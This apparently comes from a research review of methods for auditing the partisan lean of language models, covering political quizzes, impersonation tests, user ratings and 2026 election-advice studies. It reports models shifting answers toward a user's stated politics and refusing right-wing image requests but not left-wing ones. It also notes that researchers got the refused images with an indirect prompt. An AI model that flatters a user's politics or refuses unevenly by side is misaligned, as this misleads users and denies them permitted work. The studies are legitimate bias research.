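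Verma and Jaidka acknowledge that they relied on a single model and recommend comparing several. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of how French headlines portray two parties, uses the majority vote of several models and adds a human audit. Using several models can expose one model's peculiarities but can't remove a bias they share. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, 24 of the 26 models erred in the same direction. *Conflict or Strategy?* warns of this risk because its models may have learned the uneven portrayal of the parties that it set out to measure.

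A direct test would combine two of these methods. Researchers could swap the politicians' names or parties in MediaSpin's headline pairs and see whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changes its labels. They could also have people label a random sample of pairs, including some that the model labelled unbiased, without seeing the model's labels. The headlines, labels and prompt are public.

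## Audits of partisan lean and how her studies differ

In Jaidka's experiments, the model has a fixed task, such as rebutting a post, imitating a set of replies or labeling an edit. In an audit of partisan lean, researchers leave the position open and record which side the model's answers favor. The main audit designs differ in how much they restrict the answers and what they compare them with, and both choices strongly affect the result.

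### Political orientation tests

The simplest design is to give the model a political quiz meant for people, as David Rozado did with ChatGPT in 2023. For his 2025 Manhattan Institute report, he gave 20 chat models three such quizzes, including the Political Compass Test, ten times each. He asked each question separately, varying the neutral wording around it, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to match each reply to one of the allowed answers. On average, the chat models scored left of centre on both economic and social questions.

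Rozado acknowledges that people rarely ask a chatbot to pick from a fixed list, so the report adds three measures of free text. The models wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. Rozado checked whether the models' vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". GPT-4o-mini labelled the recommendations as left, centrist or right and the comments as positive, neutral or negative. The chat models leaned left overall on all three measures.

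Rozado tested the vocabulary measure on a million news articles from 48 outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' slant. The report notes that the measure could be flawed because the Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. The other two measures depend on labels from GPT-4o-mini, so any slant in those labels would carry over to the scores.

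Rozado also standardised the four measures and averaged them into a ranking. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased chat model, xAI's Grok was the second least biased, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased. Standardised scores are distances from the average of the tested models, so the ranking shows which models lean more than others but not where neutral is. Rozado warns that a different mix of measures might produce a different order. All the models predate 2025.

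The report included six base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They leaned left only mildly, so later training may strengthen the lean. But base models often give incoherent answers, and random answers would also pull their scores toward the centre. Developers had fine-tuned two models, one on left-wing text and one on right-wing text, and both scored on the expected side, which is good evidence that these measures can detect a large shift.

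### ChatGPT compared with its own idea of a partisan

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) used the Political Compass statements without relying on the quiz's scoring. They asked the model to answer each of the 62 statements as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They did this 100 times with the statements in random order, because the model's answer to a single statement could vary across the whole scale.

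Across the 62 averages, the model's own answers correlated at 0.96 with the imagined Democrat's, −0.12 with the imagined Republican's and −0.86 with those of a "radical" Republican. In the Brazilian version, the correlation was 0.97 with an imagined Lula supporter, and in the British version it was 0.98 with an imagined Labour supporter. On 62 control questions with no political content, the model's own answers closely matched those of both imagined partisans.

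These results are now dated, and they were disputed from the start. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the results came from text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. They put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly, while GPT-3.5 declined 33 and answered 24. When they made the models choose from a list, both answered directly about 80% of the time. The original study's prompt had required a fixed format without explanations, and the model never refused.

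Forcing a choice can reveal a tendency that refusals hide, so the 2023 result is still meaningful despite the objection. But it is weak evidence of what users saw. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most important bias is the one in ordinary conversations, which outsiders can't study properly without data on how people use chatbots.

They later added a more damaging objection from Colin Fraser. When Fraser reversed the order in which the prompt asked for the Democrat's and the Republican's answers, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Shuffling the statements doesn't prevent this, because the order of the roles stays the same. The check with neutral questions doesn't rule it out either, since a model that repeated its first answer for every role would pass. The 0.96 may therefore depend heavily on the layout of the prompt.

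Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, fixed some of these problems. They tested GPT-4, then used in the paid version of ChatGPT, and replaced the imagined partisans with real people's answers to a Pew Research Center survey. GPT-4 answered 19 of the survey's questions 200 times in the role of an average American. The researchers then measured how steeply its answers rose with those of left-wing respondents across the questions. The slope was 0.752 for GPT-4 and 0.447 for real average Americans, so by this measure GPT-4's average American was further left than the real one. Both slopes were close to zero when the comparison was with right-wing respondents.

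With 19 questions, the gap between the slopes is uncertain (the standard errors are 0.164 and 0.070). The test also measures GPT-4's guess about the public, not its own lean. A model could overestimate how left-wing Americans are without favouring the left in its own answers. The prompt also still contained all the questions at once and allowed no explanations.

To address the objection that nobody uses a chatbot this way, Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write short texts and produce images on the survey's themes from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. On most themes, the "average" text was more similar to the left-wing one, but on US military supremacy it was closer to the right-wing one. The images showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 also refused to make right-wing images on some themes but never refused to make a left-wing one. The researchers obtained the missing images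 with an indirect prompt and found nothing apparently offensive in them. These refusals are more persuasive than the slopes because a user who asked for such an image could have been refused too.

### Who the model thinks is asking

All these designs rely on the assumption that a prompt with no information about the asker is neutral. In April 2026, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested that assumption on six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They asked the 500 survey questions that most divide the two parties, changing only an opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

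| Stated asker | Share of questions on which the answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. They picked it 87% of the time for an asker identified as progressive and 19% of the time for one identified as conservative.

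The evidence that models adapt to a user's stated politics is strong. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of the 2024 election in which models' answers shifted to varying degrees when users gave details such as "I am a Democrat".

It is less clear that models lean left by default because they assume the asker is an academic. If that were the reason, describing the asker as someone else, with no stated politics, should remove much of the lean. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" on the 30 most partisan questions, the answers moved right by only about 0.03 on their distance measure, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. Describing the asker as a student made no difference. A model asked what someone wants to hear may also just name the answer it would have given anyway. The researchers say that the left lean under the usual prompt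 is real and that they haven't shown it would disappear under a neutral one.

They also found a flaw in the other direction in the Political Compass Test. By their count, 36 of its statements express right-wing views and 20 express left-wing ones, so a model that agreed with everything would score on the right. A general tendency to agree therefore does not explain the models' left-wing scores.

### Ratings by users

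Researchers can also avoid forced choices by letting models answer freely and having the public judge the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes one such study by Andrew Hall of Stanford, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers.

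On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, so suspicion among Republicans can't explain the whole result. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports averages of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where negative means toward the Democrats. People saw a left slant in o3 on 27 topics and none on the other three. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21.

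Hall accepts that people can see slant in a correct answer and none in a wrong one. This matters less for questions that depend on values, which made up most of the study. The researchers also found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted and better in quality, so a company can reduce perceived slant without retraining the model.

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer repeated the ratings in late summer 2025. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Grok the furthest left. More recently, the *Washington Post* asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, political questions. According to The Decoder, most still leaned left, but Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers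 80% of the time.

### Voting advice before the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. The local electorate had a limited effect, with GPT choosing the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. A year earlier, Americans had rated Grok's answers as the most left-wing of any major model's. The two results involve different versions and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but neither reliably shows how Grok handles politics in general.

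OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that its result doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A Princeton audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), supports the company on outright endorsements. Its 160 participants, in five states with competitive Senate races, installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

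The audit was mainly about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced them. ChatGPT's answers vary even within the same setting, so the researchers subtracted the usual difference between two such answers from the difference between settings. This left an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

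Some individual changes were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

The analysis is preliminary, and it measures the effect of memory, not ChatGPT's baseline lean. AI judges are therefore less of a problem here than in an ordinary audit. Hall reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's, but the same judges rated responses with memory on and off, so a constant slant of their own would mostly cancel out. Even with memory off, the model can often still see a user's name and approximate location. The Princeton result also helps interpret the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel, because it shows that ChatGPT does adapt to users' politics in real accounts, but that the average effect seems slight when they don't state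 their party in the question.

### One statement under three methods

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer asked language models whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty. Researchers can reword this question as a statement, "The United States should abolish the death penalty", and use it in a questionnaire, an impersonation test and a request for counter-arguments like those in Jaidka's Counterfire study.

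| Method | The model's task | Possible sign of bias | What the method would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | It agrees in nearly every run | Whether it would express this view in a normal conversation |
| Impersonation | Answer as itself, as a Democrat and as a Republican | Its own answer matches the Democrat's | Whether its idea of either party is accurate |
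| Counter-arguments | Rebut one post for abolition and one against it | One rebuttal is clearly better | Which side it would choose |

A single statement, such as opposition to the death penalty, can't establish a lean under any of these methods, because plenty of people on the right oppose it too. Researchers would need many statements and repeated runs.

Even then, the methods could give different results without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model agrees with abolishing the death penalty nine times out of ten, and also agrees when impersonating a Democrat but not when impersonating a Republican. The questionnaire and the impersonation test would both record a left-leaning answer. If asked for rebuttals, the same model might cite wrongful convictions against a supporter of the death penalty and deterrence against an opponent, and argue both equally well. Counterfire's ratings would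 show no difference between the sides.

To measure partisan lean, Counterfire would need a version of the task in which the model receives a post without being told to oppose it. Researchers could then count how often it agrees, disagrees or declines, using left-wing and right-wing posts on the same subjects. PaLM 2 sometimes failed to oppose the post even when instructed to. If it failed much more often with left-wing posts than with comparable right-wing ones, that would suggest a lean strong enough to override the instruction.

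To compare the quality of rebuttals to the two sides, researchers would need raters from both parties, because Republicans and Democrats in the study of 24 models saw different amounts of slant in the same answers. They would also need posts matched for tone and evidence.

Researchers could extend Churina and Jaidka's fine-tuning experiment more simply, by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a set of political questions before and after training it on Reddit or Twitter posts. Rozado's results for the deliberately left-wing and right-wing models suggest that this test would detect a large shift. But some output from Churina and Jaidka's fine-tuned models was incoherent, and such answers could be mistaken for a move to the centre, as may have happened with Rozado's base models.

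The ChangeMyView posts in Counterfire also reveal their writers' politics, so a model might answer conservatives and progressives differently because it adapts to the person it is addressing. To separate this from the model's own lean, researchers could present each post as a third person's and vary the stated politics of the user who asks for the rebuttal.
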